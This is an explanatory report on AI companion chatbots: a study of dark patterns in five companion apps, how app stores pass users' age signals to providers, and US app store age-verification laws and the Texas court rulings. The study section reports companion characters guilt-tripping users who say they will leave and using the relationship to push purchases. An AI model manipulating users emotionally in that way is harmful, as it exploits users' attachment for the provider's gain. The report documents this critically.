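In November 2025, researchers installed the apps on factory-reset phones and followed a script in three rounds. In the first, a researcher opened an account and set up a character. In the second, the same researcher explored every free feature, including settings, shops and games, and sent a few messages. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see how it would prompt the user to return. Two researchers independently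 annotated each app's recordings from the second and third rounds.

They looked for "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that manipulate choices or information for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense. They also recorded features that make a character seem human, and erotic or objectifying content:

| App | Dark patterns | Humanlike features | Erotic or objectifying content |
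|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 0 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 2 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 4 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 2 |

The researchers found more dark patterns, or manipulative design features, in Replika than in any other app they studied, but no erotic content. A rating system that checks for sex and violence would therefore flag little in the parts of Replika they saw. The counts are only a rough guide, because they treat every instance as equal and an app with more screens has more to count.

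Many of the dark patterns concerned money. In all five apps, users learned that a feature cost extra only after they tried to use it. In Paradot, for example, a user who clicked to see the character's new "memories" got an advertisement for an upgrade instead. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

Other designs made the relationship a reason to return or pay. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a daily reward for opening the app and tracked the relationship through levels, some of which unlocked greater "intimacy". Replika showed the companion behind its subscription offers and had it react happily when the user bought it things. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them.

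The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", and Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. These are single replies from short sessions, so they don't show how a character behaves after months of use. Some users also enjoy the humanlike behavior that the researchers treat as a risk. In a sample of Google Play reviews, comments on it were more often favorable than critical.

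Linky's users received sexually explicit messages, including descriptions of sexual acts, and the researchers could not always tell whether a person or an AI had written them. The app also showed sexualized content on its opening screen, before users had asked for any. Google's existing policies on sexual content seem to cover much of this, so the failure here was probably in enforcement.

The study does not report on age checks, minimum ages or store ratings, so it cannot show how easily a child could get into these apps. Rauh and colleagues worry about children and teenagers, whose ideas about relationships are still forming. They cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 52% regularly used AI companions. The survey did not limit that category to these five apps.

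The researchers found that all five providers' terms of use contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the character writes and their own safety. Every provider except Replika's also reserved the right to change the terms immediately and without notice.

Users who want to contest such clauses might have to do so far from home. Linky's terms specify Singapore for disputes or governing law, Nomi's specify Maryland, and Replika's and Paradot's specify California. Rauh and colleagues consider this incompatible with EU consumer rights when people get the apps through stores operating in the EU. They call for more work on the stores' role in making such apps available there, and recommend that services people reach through a store have governance or assurance mechanisms to protect consumers from malpractice.

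## Passing a user's age from the store to the chatbot

A provider can apply its minimum age only if it has some idea how old its users are. Apps can now request an age signal through Apple's Declared Age Range interface or Google's Play Age Signals interface. Both base the signal on the birth date on the user's account, but neither gives the app that date.

### From the account to the reply

Suppose a fifteen-year-old installs the invented chatbot from the earlier examples. The age signal reaches the chatbot in five steps:

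1. The teenager or a parent creates an Apple or Google account and enters a birth date.
2. In some places the company checks the age, for example with a payment card or an identity document. In others it accepts the date as entered.
3. The company keeps the date with the account, and its software works out an age range from it.
4. The chatbot app requests the range and receives a range, a refusal or an error.
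5. The app passes the answer to the provider's server, which applies the right settings, such as hidden instructions that forbid romantic role-play.

The last step is entirely up to the provider. Apple's *Declared Age Range* warns developers that they are "solely responsible" for complying with the law, and that the age may be only what the user or a parent declared.

### Apple's Declared Age Range

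The app first sets its "age gates", the ages at which its behavior changes. The example in Apple's *AgeRangeService* uses gates of 13, 15 and 18, which puts our teenager in the 15–17 range. According to PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*, an app can set at most three gates, and each range must span at least two years.

Local law can override the age cutoffs a developer sets. In Texas the ranges are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over, so a provider that wanted to allow something at 15 but not at 14 could not tell the two ages apart.

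Users outside those regions can usually refuse to share their age range. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* describes three settings: Ask First, Always and Never. A parent chooses the setting for a child in a family group. Adults choose for themselves, as do teenagers who are not in a family group. Where the law requires sharing, Apple sets the option to Always and restricts changes to it.

If a user declines to share their age, Apple places no restrictions on the app and leaves the next step to the developer, according to a reply in the forum thread *Privacy And security Questions*. If the chatbot then gives its adult version to everyone who declines, a teenager can get it by tapping "decline". If it defaults to the teenage version, adults have a reason to share their age, but those who decline for the sake of privacy get a more limited product.

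Apple also tells the app how the age was established. At first it reported only whether the user or a guardian had declared the age. In iOS 26.2 Apple added separate values for a payment card, a government ID and other methods, but returned them only in certain regions. From iOS 26.5 these are merged into a single value, "confirmed", leaving self-declared and guardian-declared as the only other values, according to k-ID's *Apple iOS "confirmed" age signals are now accepted*.

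k-ID, which provides age checks for games, treats "confirmed" as verified and can skip its own age question when it receives that value. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the value covers both a credit card and a government ID, and a provider that needs the stronger evidence can no longer tell which one Apple used.

Apple delays some updates to a user's age range. After a child turns 13, the interface still returns "12 or under" until the anniversary of the first answer, as Apple explained at its 2025 developer conference. The delay stops an app from learning a child's birthday by asking every day. It also means that someone who first shares an age range a month before turning 18 may get the teenage chatbot for eleven months after that birthday, unless they reset the answer in the phone's settings.

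### Google's Play Age Signals

Google's default ranges are 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. A developer can replace them by entering up to three minimum ages, at least two years apart, and can change these once a year. Google's *Understand age signals responses* also sets out four tiers for how the age was established:

| Tier | Basis for the age |
|---|---|
| A | The user gave it to Google, which may or may not have confirmed it |
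| B | A parent or guardian manages it |
| C | A credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID |
| D | A government ID combined with a selfie, or a digital ID |

Google returns tiers C and D only where the law requires age verification, as in Texas. Elsewhere, it returns tier A both for adults who have proved their age with a digital ID and for those who only typed in a birth date. Google may therefore have much better evidence of a user's age than it passes on, and a provider in most countries has to treat an adult's age signal as an unverified claim.

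Even tier C is hard to interpret, since it can rest on a government ID, an email address or an age estimate from a selfie. Biometric Update's *Google publishes guidance on Play Age Signals API* reports that Google Play is introducing facial age estimation as part of its response to state laws.

Where sharing is voluntary, Google does not share a child's age range by default. Parents can turn sharing on in Family Link, Google's parental control app, and one setting covers every app that uses the interface, according to *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* (Feng, 2026). A parent who shares a child's age range with a chatbot therefore also shares it with any games and shopping apps that request it. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* forbids developers from using the signal for advertising, profiling or analytics, and Google can remove apps that do.

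The two companies have introduced their interfaces at different speeds:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Worldwide since September 2025, on iOS 26 or later | Planned for Australia and Canada by mid-August 2026, and for all other users later in the year |
| Signals under local law | New accounts in Texas from June 4, 2026; dates announced for new accounts in Utah (May 6) and Louisiana (July 1); also Brazil | Brazil from March 17, 2026; Texas accounts created after May 28, 2026 |
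| Delay after a birthday | Until the anniversary of the first answer | Two to eight weeks |

The Apple dates come from PPC Land. Google's come from Feng and from Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*.

### Significant changes and withdrawn consent

Some laws require a parent to approve an app again when it changes significantly, and both companies have built a process for it.

Apple's *Implementing age assurance and permissions* includes a sample app that first checks whether the user's region has such a rule. If the user is a minor, the app sends a description of the change to the parent's device, and if the parent refuses, the child can't use the app. Verified adults only have to acknowledge the change, and only where local law requires it. The app blocks adults with unverified accounts until they verify them.

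With Google, the developer enters a description of the new feature and a future effective date in Play Console, and Google asks the parents of supervised users in the relevant regions to approve it. The app then receives a status of approved, pending or declined. Google leaves it to the developer to restrict the feature until a parent approves. Approvals are cumulative, so a parent who turned down a romantic persona in April can't approve a new homework tool in June without also approving the persona.

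The provider decides whether a change is significant enough to report. PPC Land notes that a change in age rating counts under Texas law, so adding a romantic persona that raised a chatbot's rating from 13+ to 18+ would qualify. It is much less clear whether switching to a warmer model counts if the rating stays the same. Google's process does not depend on a new release of the app, so a provider can use it for changes made on its own servers. Apple's sample code ties each change to a version of the app, so a provider would have to adapt it for those changes.

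Parents can also withdraw consent. Apple then sends the provider's server a notice called RESCIND_CONSENT. According to *The Consent Lifecycle*, a post on an independent developer's blog, the notice contains a signed record of the app's installation, which exists even if the user has never bought anything. Google gives each supervised installation an ID and lists the IDs of revoked installations in Play Console for three months, according to Google's *Review revoked app approvals*.

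These notices identify an app installation, not a chatbot account. If the provider has not stored the installation's ID with the account, it cannot tell which user's consent was withdrawn, and the child may be able to continue the same conversation on the chatbot's website.

It is also unclear how a provider should learn that a parent who withdrew consent has given it again. In *Declared Age Range* on the Apple Developer Forums, one developer could find no documented signal for renewed consent and asked Apple to identify one. Without such a signal, a provider might keep blocking a child whose parent has approved the app again, or readmit a child whose parent has not.

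### Providers' own checks

Some providers also estimate age themselves, which lets them cover people who use their websites or refuse to share an age range. OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use the service and what age they have stated. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can correct this by submitting a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

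The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, who would then get the adult version. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many adults were misclassified as minors, because a provider can identify more minors by treating more adults as minors.

Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. To enforce this, it combined its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. Mistakes matter more under this rule than under OpenAI's, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the main product, not just some of its content.

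If a store's age signal relies on an unchecked birth date, a chatbot provider can still correct a false one by predicting the user's age from their behavior. The prediction is likely to be least reliable in a new user's first conversations, when there is little behavior to go on. A provider can reasonably treat the user as a minor if either the store's signal or the prediction indicates that they are one. This would catch more minors but also put more adults in the teenage version.

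### How accurate face estimation is

Face estimation is the best-measured of these methods. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs. On a large set of visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years in either direction, down from 4.3 years in 2014. The photographs show people of many ages, so this average is only a rough guide to errors among teenagers. Newer programs may also do better.

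Australia's government-funded age assurance trial tested the technology on school students, who are closer to the ages that matter here. Australia's ABC reported in June 2025 that the face scans estimated age to within 18 months in 85% of cases. An error of 18 months can still classify a 15-year-old as 16 or older, or a 17-year-old as 18 or older.

To see what such errors mean for a chatbot, take 1,000 users aged 15 and 1,000 aged 19, and a provider that wants to separate minors from adults at 18. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

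- Every user is halfway through the year, so their true ages are 15.5 and 19.5.
- Errors in face estimation follow a bell curve centered on the true age.
- In the small-error case, 85% of estimates fall within 1.5 years, as in the Australian report. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.04 years.
- In the large-error case, the average error is 3.1 years, as in NIST's test. This gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 years.
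- Under self-declaration, 30% of the fifteen-year-olds claim to be adults and every nineteen-year-old tells the truth. The 30% is an illustration and not a measurement.
- When asked for a document, 90% of the nineteen-year-olds provide one, and no fifteen-year-old gets past the check.
- Everyone scans their own face.

Face estimation misclassifies a fifteen-year-old if the estimate is at least 2.5 years too high, and a nineteen-year-old if it is more than 1.5 years too low. In the small-error case, 15% of estimates miss by more than 1.5 years. Half of those are too low, which makes 7.5%, or 75 of the nineteen-year-olds. The bell curve gives the other numbers:

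| Method | Aged 15, treated as adults | Aged 19, treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 300 | 0 |
| Face estimation, small error | 8 | 75 |
| Face estimation, large error | 260 | 350 |
| Small error, document if estimated under 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Large error, document if estimated under 18 | 260 | 35 |
| Small error, document if estimated under 21 | 0 | 93 |
| Large error, document if estimated under 21 | 78 | 65 |

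People can usually appeal with a document if the scan classifies them as under 18, but this helps only adults. A fifteen-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to appeal, so appeals don't reduce the number of misclassified minors.

To catch those minors, the provider has to ask people who look a few years older than 18 for documents. If it asks everyone who looks under 21, the number of fifteen-year-olds treated as adults falls from 260 to 78 in the large-error case. But in the small-error case, it would also ask 925 of the 1,000 nineteen-year-olds for a document. Of those, 93 would not provide one, which is more than the 75 whom the scan alone got wrong.

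The choice of face estimation program therefore matters more than the choice between face estimation and self-declaration. A program with the large error would be little better at keeping out fifteen-year-olds than asking users for their birth date, and it would also wrongly restrict a third of nineteen-year-olds.

The self-declaration row also applies to any store signal that rests on an unchecked birth date.

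### Where the chain breaks

An age signal describes the account on the device, which may not belong to the person using it. If a child borrows a parent's tablet, the chatbot receives the parent's age. Neither interface detects this, so a provider that wants to catch it has to rely on its own prediction of the user's age, which may be unreliable when a parent and a child chat from the same account.

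Changing accounts can also cause problems. A developer on Apple's forum reported signing out of a parent's account, keeping the data on the device and signing in to a child's account. Apple's request for an age range did not appear, the system returned an error, and the app let the child in. Apple had not replied to the post. Whatever the cause, an app would avoid the worst of the problem by giving its cautious version after an error, as it would after a refusal.

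Older accounts are a larger gap. PPC Land reports that the Texas checks apply to new accounts, and that Apple says existing accounts on iOS 18 and earlier are unaffected. A teenager who set up an account years ago with a false birth date may never face a check. Apple explained in the same 2025 session that parents can now correct the age on a child's account more easily, but they have to notice the error first.

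Requiring users to share their age range may not always work either. *Age assurance in Texas*, a developer's forum post, reports that users in Texas could still decline to share it, even though Apple's interface marked sharing as required. Apple had not replied to the post, and the developer may have misread the test results.

A provider that relies on the interface to list its legal duties can also miss one, as an Apple engineer noted in reply to jarrodlombardo-eventbase in *isEligibleForAgeFeatures and different legal requirements for different regions*. When a new law takes effect, Apple's list of required features may be empty for a user the law covers, but the developer must still comply.

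Finally, the provider may receive an accurate age and do nothing with it. Google promises developers "complete agency" over how to adapt their apps. That freedom is reasonable for a weather app, but companion chatbots have it too. Neither company's interface tells the store what the app did with the age range. A reviewer could check by opening the chatbot with a test account set to age 15 and trying to start a romance, but neither company's published instructions for these interfaces mention such a test.

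US children's privacy law puts some pressure on chatbot providers. A provider that receives an age signal for a child under 13 has "actual knowledge" of the child's age under that law, PPC Land notes, and can no longer say it assumed its users were adults. But where requesting the signal is optional, the law gives a careless provider a reason not to request it.

An accurate age signal also does little good if the provider has misjudged which ages its product is suitable for. PPC Land cites research on 4,346 AI companion apps, 60% of which had ratings that made them accessible to minors. If such an app sets its age limit at 13 because it is rated 13+, it will correctly identify our fifteen-year-old as fifteen and grant access.

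## What US app store laws require, and how the courts have treated them

In most places, a chatbot provider can choose whether to request an age signal, and users can often refuse to share one. Five American states have passed laws that limit these choices. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. California requires operating systems to record a child's age and pass it to apps, but it doesn't require proof of that age or a parent's consent to the download.

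Only the Texas duties have taken effect so far. A federal judge blocked them shortly before they were due to start, and an appeals court lifted the block five months later.

### Five statutes compared

Utah passed the first app store accountability act, then rewrote much of it in the *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026). Texas's *App Store Accountability Act* (SB 2420) passed in 2025 by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 120 to 9 in the House. Louisiana's *House Bill No. 977* (2026) replaced the state's 2025 law before it took effect. Alabama's governor signed HB 161 on February 17, 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*. LexBlog describes that law's penalties. Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors* (2026) explains how California's AB 1043 works. The California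 penalties and start date below come from the law as the governor signed it in October 2025.

| | Texas | Utah | Louisiana | Alabama | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Stores for phones and tablets; developers who use them | The same, plus pre-installed apps | Also stores for computers, game consoles and virtual reality headsets | App stores and developers | Operating systems, app stores and developers |
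| Age check | "Commercially reasonable" verification when a user opens an account | Verification designed to be accurate; for minors, it must include a parent's statement | Similar to Utah's; may use a state-authorized system | Verification, with rules from the attorney general | Age or birth date entered when an adult sets up a child's device |
| Parent's consent | For each download and each purchase | Before downloads and purchases | Before downloads, and before turning on in-app purchases | Before downloads and purchases | Not required |
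| Developer's main duties | Rate the app and each purchase; check age and consent; report significant changes | Check age and consent; report a narrower set of changes | Use the age signal for legal age limits and safeguards; report significant changes | Report significant changes | Request the signal at download and launch |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $7,500 per violation | Up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional |
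| Who may sue | Attorney general; possibly private parties | Only harmed minors and their parents | Attorney general, after 45 days' notice | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Duties start | May 28, 2026 | May 6, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Several of these dates changed in 2026, so older guides may be out of date. Apple had announced age signals for Utah in May 2026 and Louisiana in July 2026, but both states then postponed their requirements to 2027. Louisiana's governor signed the delay on May 15, less than seven weeks before the law was originally due to take effect, according to Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* (2026).

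Utah's law lets families sue a store or developer for enforcing its terms against a minor without a parent's consent, for knowingly misrepresenting the information it gives parents, or for improperly sharing age data. The duty to check ages is in a different subsection, so a parent apparently cannot sue a store merely for skipping the check. A store that skipped it would still take a risk, because it could not enforce its terms against any child whose parent had not consented.

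Texas treats a violation of its app store law as a deceptive trade practice. This could lead to private lawsuits as well as action by the attorney general, according to *State App Store Accountability Acts Introduce New Obligations for App Developers* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

All four consent laws ban enforcing terms against a minor without a parent's consent, which could matter a good deal for companion chatbots. Rauh and colleagues found clauses in five companion apps implying that users alone are responsible for their safety and for what the character writes. If a chatbot harmed a teenager whose parent had never consented, the provider could not rely on such a clause. The rule may also help providers, since a parent's approval could make it easier to hold the child to the terms.

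### When the store and the provider disagree about age

Some providers estimate a user's age from behavior, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. If the app store's signal indicates that a user is an adult but the provider estimates that the user is a minor, the laws in Utah and Louisiana treat the conflict differently.

Utah requires a developer to use the lower of the two ages when it first sets its safety features and defaults. A parent can adjust the settings afterwards. The rule covers age data that the developer has "independently collected", which may or may not include an age predicted from how someone chats.

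Louisiana lets a developer rely on the app store's age signal unless the developer has actual knowledge that its own information is more accurate, for example because the user gave it proof of age. A prediction of the user's age would rarely count as actual knowledge. A provider in Louisiana could therefore give the adult version of its chatbot to someone its own system had marked as a probable teenager.

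Utah also lets a developer ask the store to block minors from downloading its app. That would suit Anthropic, which bars minors from using Claude but currently stops them only after they have installed it. The store would then enforce the developer's minimum age at download, whatever age rating it shows for the app.

### A fifteen-year-old in Texas

A fifteen-year-old in Houston gets her first iPhone in September 2026 and wants the invented chatbot from the earlier examples, which is rated 13+. Under the Texas law, this is what should happen:

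1. **Account:** Apple verifies that she is in the 13-to-15 age band when she creates her account.
2. **Parent:** Apple requires a link to her mother's account, after verifying that her mother is an adult with legal authority to make decisions for her.
3. **Consent:** When she tries to download the chatbot, her mother sees the app's rating, the reasons for it, the data the app collects and how the developer protects that data. Her mother approves this one download. A paid subscription would need another approval.
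4. **Age signal:** Apple makes the girl's age band and her mother's consent available to the provider, which must have a system for checking both.
5. **New feature:** The next April, the provider decides to add a romantic persona that will raise the rating to 18+. It notifies Apple beforehand, and Apple must ask her mother to consent again.

The second step may be the hardest. A payment card is some evidence that its holder is an adult, but does not show that the holder is this girl's mother. The Act does not name a method for either check. It protects stores that apply "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith, so the industry will largely decide how much proof is enough.

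The Texas law does not stop the girl from using the romantic persona if her mother approves it. The law does not list features that a provider must turn off for minors. It also allows a minor to use an app rated for adults if a parent consents, although the provider's own terms might forbid this.

A provider must delete the age data it received from the store once it has finished verifying the user. This is an obstacle for a provider that wants to be more careful, because it needs to know in every conversation that the user is a minor. The Act allows providers to use the data for safety features and default settings, so a provider could probably delete the age band and leave the teenage settings on. It is unclear whether those settings also count as data it must delete.

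### What counts as a significant change

Texas requires notice of a "significant change" to an app's terms of service or privacy policy. Under the Act, this includes any change that affects the app's rating, collects a new type of data, adds a new way to spend money, or "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of the app.

The romantic persona clearly meets the part of the definition about ratings. But the notice duty applies to changes in the terms and the privacy policy, so a provider that added the persona without editing either document could argue that it had nothing to report. That reading would let a provider avoid the rule by writing vague terms, and the reference to functionality suggests that legislators wanted the duty to cover more than edits to those documents.

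Switching to a warmer model that sometimes flirts is a harder case. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit read a material change as one that could influence whether a parent lets a minor keep using the app. Many parents would want to know that a homework helper had begun to flirt, so the new model probably counts, even if the provider changed no feature and kept the same rating. This assumes that the notice duty covers changes outside the terms and the privacy policy. The court's test is broader than Apple's rule on hidden features, which targets developers who mislead Apple's reviewers.

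Utah removed functionality and user experience from its definition in 2026, while Louisiana kept the broader wording. In Utah, a change counts only if the developer materially modifies its terms or privacy policy in a way that alters the rating, the content descriptions or the categories of data, or introduces purchases or advertisements for the first time. The persona could qualify because of its effect on the rating, but the warmer model would not if the rating and descriptions stayed the same.

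Broader wording could also discourage safety updates. Google told the Texas court that developers might put them off if each one required millions of minors to get their parents' consent again. Google has an interest in making that argument, but it applies with some force to chatbots. Making a chatbot more cautious about self-harm changes the user experience, so a strict reading of the wording would require new consent.

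### The same teenager in California

If the same family lived in Los Angeles and the mother set up the phone in January 2027, after AB 1043 takes effect, she would enter her daughter's birth date. The operating system would turn it into an age bracket without checking the date against a document. The girl could then install the chatbot. California law would not require anyone to ask her mother, though her mother could still turn on Apple's own approval setting.

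The provider must request the age signal when the girl downloads the app and when she launches it. Once the provider receives the signal, the law treats it as having actual knowledge of her age range. If the provider adds the romantic persona in April, the girl's mother gets no notice, but the provider can no longer claim that it thought the girl was an adult.

How much the age signal protects her depends on other laws, because AB 1043 gives the provider her age range but doesn't specify what a chatbot may do with a fifteen-year-old. If another law requires providers to treat minors differently, a provider that receives the signal can't easily claim it didn't know she was a minor.

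The Texas law lets the girl's mother decide whether to allow the app, while California's gives the provider information it could use in every conversation. The Texas protection therefore depends on a careful parent, and California's depends on a careful provider and an honest phone setup. If the girl sets up the phone herself and enters her mother's birth year, the chatbot will receive a signal that she is an adult. Texas, by contrast, requires Apple to verify the age of anyone opening a new account.

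Age verification also burdens adults. In Texas, an adult must prove his age even to download a weather app. Bloomberg Government notes that centralized checks may involve identity documents, credit cards or biometrics, and could discourage people from using apps anonymously. Some people may value that anonymity highly when they ask chatbots about illnesses, debts or marriages.

### A federal version

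Congress could replace these state laws or add to them. In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act. Like the Utah and Texas laws, it is based on age checks and parental consent. Such bills were still proposals in August 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*).

A federal law's effect on the states would depend largely on its preemption clause, the part that determines which state laws it overrides. If Congress set only a minimum, Texas could keep requiring consent for each download, and California could keep its unverified signal alongside the federal check. If Congress barred states from regulating the same subject, providers would have one set of rules, but states could no longer add protections Congress had left out. The wording would be especially important to chatbot providers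 because a broad clause might also override state laws on how chatbots treat minors.

### The Texas injunction of December 2025

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, sued Texas on October 16, 2025. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) described the law as "a broad censorship regime" covering every mobile app. The group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas sued the same day, together with two Texas minors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DWT Files 1A Challenge to Texas App Store Law* (2025).

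Both suits relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. On December 23, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it with a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Western District of Texas, 2025), he compared the law to one that would require every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door, and to get a parent's consent before a child could enter and again before the child could buy a book.

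Pitman applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. He chose that test partly because Texas does not require consent for certain emergency apps or for apps from nonprofits that run college admissions tests. A teenager could therefore download the College Board's app freely but would need consent for a newspaper's, which Pitman saw as favoring some subjects over others. He added that Texas had admitted it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful.

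The law failed the test mainly because it was too broad. It covers dictionary and weather apps as well as social media, but Texas offered no evidence that downloading an app without permission harms a child regardless of what the app does. Pitman suggested narrower options, such as encouraging voluntary filters, teaching parents to use them, or regulating apps that the state could show to be addictive. He also noted that minors could reach much of the same content through Safari, the iPhone's built-in browser.

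Chatbots were a minor part of the case. Thayer and Meg Leta Jones, a professor, told the court in a supporting brief about "suicides following chatbot interactions". Pitman called the harms described in such briefs substantial, but pointed out that Texas itself had never given them as its reason for the law. A state that defended its law specifically as a response to the dangers of chatbots, and gave evidence of those dangers, would have presented him with a different case.

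He also found parts of the law too vague. Developers face liability for knowingly misrepresenting a rating, yet Texas does not explain what content suits each age band. The attorney general might also treat each new song on Apple Music as a new opportunity to buy something, or Spotify's addition of podcasts as a material change.

### The appeal and the start of enforcement

Texas appealed, and on May 28, 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended the injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026) reported that their two-paragraph order gave no explanation. The law took effect immediately, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), another Wiley alert. Apple began providing signals for new Texas accounts on June 4.

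Goldman (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, criticized the judges for changing the status quo without giving reasons. He considers such an unexplained order virtually impossible to appeal. For a week, companies had to obey the law without knowing why the court had revived it. Goldman opposes all laws that require age checks online, but his procedural complaint does not depend on that view.

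The reasons came on June 4, in an order that replaced the first one and suspended the injunction for the whole appeal. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the result, so the reasoning has the support of two of the three judges. They were also predicting who would probably win, which is less than a final ruling. They disagreed with Pitman on almost every point:

| Issue | Pitman, December 2025 | Fifth Circuit, June 2026 |
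|---|---|---|
| Level of scrutiny | Strict | Intermediate at most |
| Exemptions from parental consent | Favor some content over other content | Probably acceptable |
| Rules on ratings and changes | Too vague | Clear enough, with protection for good faith |
| An invalid part of the law | Brings down the whole law | A court can cut it out |
| Who an injunction should protect | Everyone the law covers | Only the plaintiffs and identified CCIA members |

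The dispute over who an injunction protects comes from *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited orders that block a policy for everyone. Apple and Google belong to CCIA, so even an injunction limited to its members could free the two main stores from the law. A small companion app outside CCIA would still have its own duties under the Act, but might then have no store signal to check.

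CCIA and the students asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction. It declined without comment on July 6, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, and ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito denied the challengers' requests in two one-sentence orders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*. The orders did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Stanciuc calls the decision the clearest sign yet that the app store is becoming America's online age checkpoint, which may be right about where things are heading.

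The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in New Orleans on August 4. William Peterson, the Texas solicitor general, compared app stores to shopping malls and asked the judges to send the case back to Pitman with instructions to treat the law as content-neutral. The June order lets Texas enforce the law until the panel decides.

The full Fifth Circuit has agreed to rehear a dispute over a separate Texas law that requires companies to filter content for underage users. In July, a smaller panel partly upheld a block on that law, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. The full court's decision would bind later panels on any question of law the two cases share.

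### Why the Utah lawsuit ended

CCIA sued Utah on February 5, 2026, asking a federal court to declare the state's original law unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah’s App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). CCIA (2026) said the governor signed the amendments six weeks later, and that the legislature had passed them in response to its constitutional claims. On April 21, CCIA agreed to dismiss the case, McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* (2026) reports.

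The key amendment removed enforcement by the state, so only families can sue under the law. A company that challenges a law before it takes effect usually sues the official who would enforce it, and CCIA no longer had an official to sue. McDermott warns that companies may have to wait until a parent sues and then argue in their defense that the law is unconstitutional. Until then, they have to comply with a law that no court has examined or risk paying damages.

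Other amendments correspond to weaknesses Pitman had found in the Texas law. Utah dropped its law's reference to changes in functionality and made clear that the law does not require anyone to create an age rating. It also removed the exemption for emergency apps, the kind of exception that had led Pitman to apply strict scrutiny.

That last change may make the law easier to defend, but it is bad for some children. The old exemption covered crisis hotlines. Once the duties start, a minor in Utah will need a parent's consent to download a hotline's app, even if the crisis involves that parent. The child can still call the hotline or use its website. Louisiana's new law also has no such exemption from parental consent for downloads, while Texas has kept one that two federal judges consider lawful.

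### Whether the laws regulate speech or contracts

Texas argues that its law concerns agreements between minors and technology companies. Anyone who downloads an app accepts terms of service, which may allow the company to collect data and may waive the right to sue in court. The Fifth Circuit largely accepted this argument. It described app listings as offers of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. It also suggested that the law may regulate only business conduct with an incidental connection to speech, not speech itself.

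Pitman answered that people use apps to read news, watch films and talk to each other, and that a law does not become commercial merely because people get those apps through a store. He relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to another restriction on purchases, a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

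The contract argument is strongest for companion chatbots. Users enter a continuing relationship with a company that may record intimate conversations, charge a subscription and change its terms without notice. Buying a novel involves nothing like that, so the bookstore comparison leaves out much of what might worry a parent.

The Texas law requires the same consent for a dictionary app that collects no data as for an app with harsh terms or heavy data collection. It does not cover the terms a teenager accepts on a chatbot's website, where the company may collect just as much data. If the law is meant to protect minors from unfair contracts, it applies to many harmless ones while missing some of the worst.

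Peterson's shopping mall analogy has a similar problem. Most of what a mall sells is not speech, which helps Texas's case, but a law requiring malls to check every visitor's age would still keep people out of the bookstores inside.

Neither court decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. They did not need to, because the law applies to all apps alike, and many carry speech that the First Amendment clearly protects.

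### Which level of scrutiny applies

If the law regulates commercial speech, or burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must then show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

The level of scrutiny determines how much the law's gaps matter. Pitman, applying strict scrutiny, treated the omission of browsers and websites as a reason to block the law, because it suggests that Texas is not seriously pursuing its stated aim. The Fifth Circuit replied that intermediate scrutiny allows a state to deal with one part of a problem at a time.

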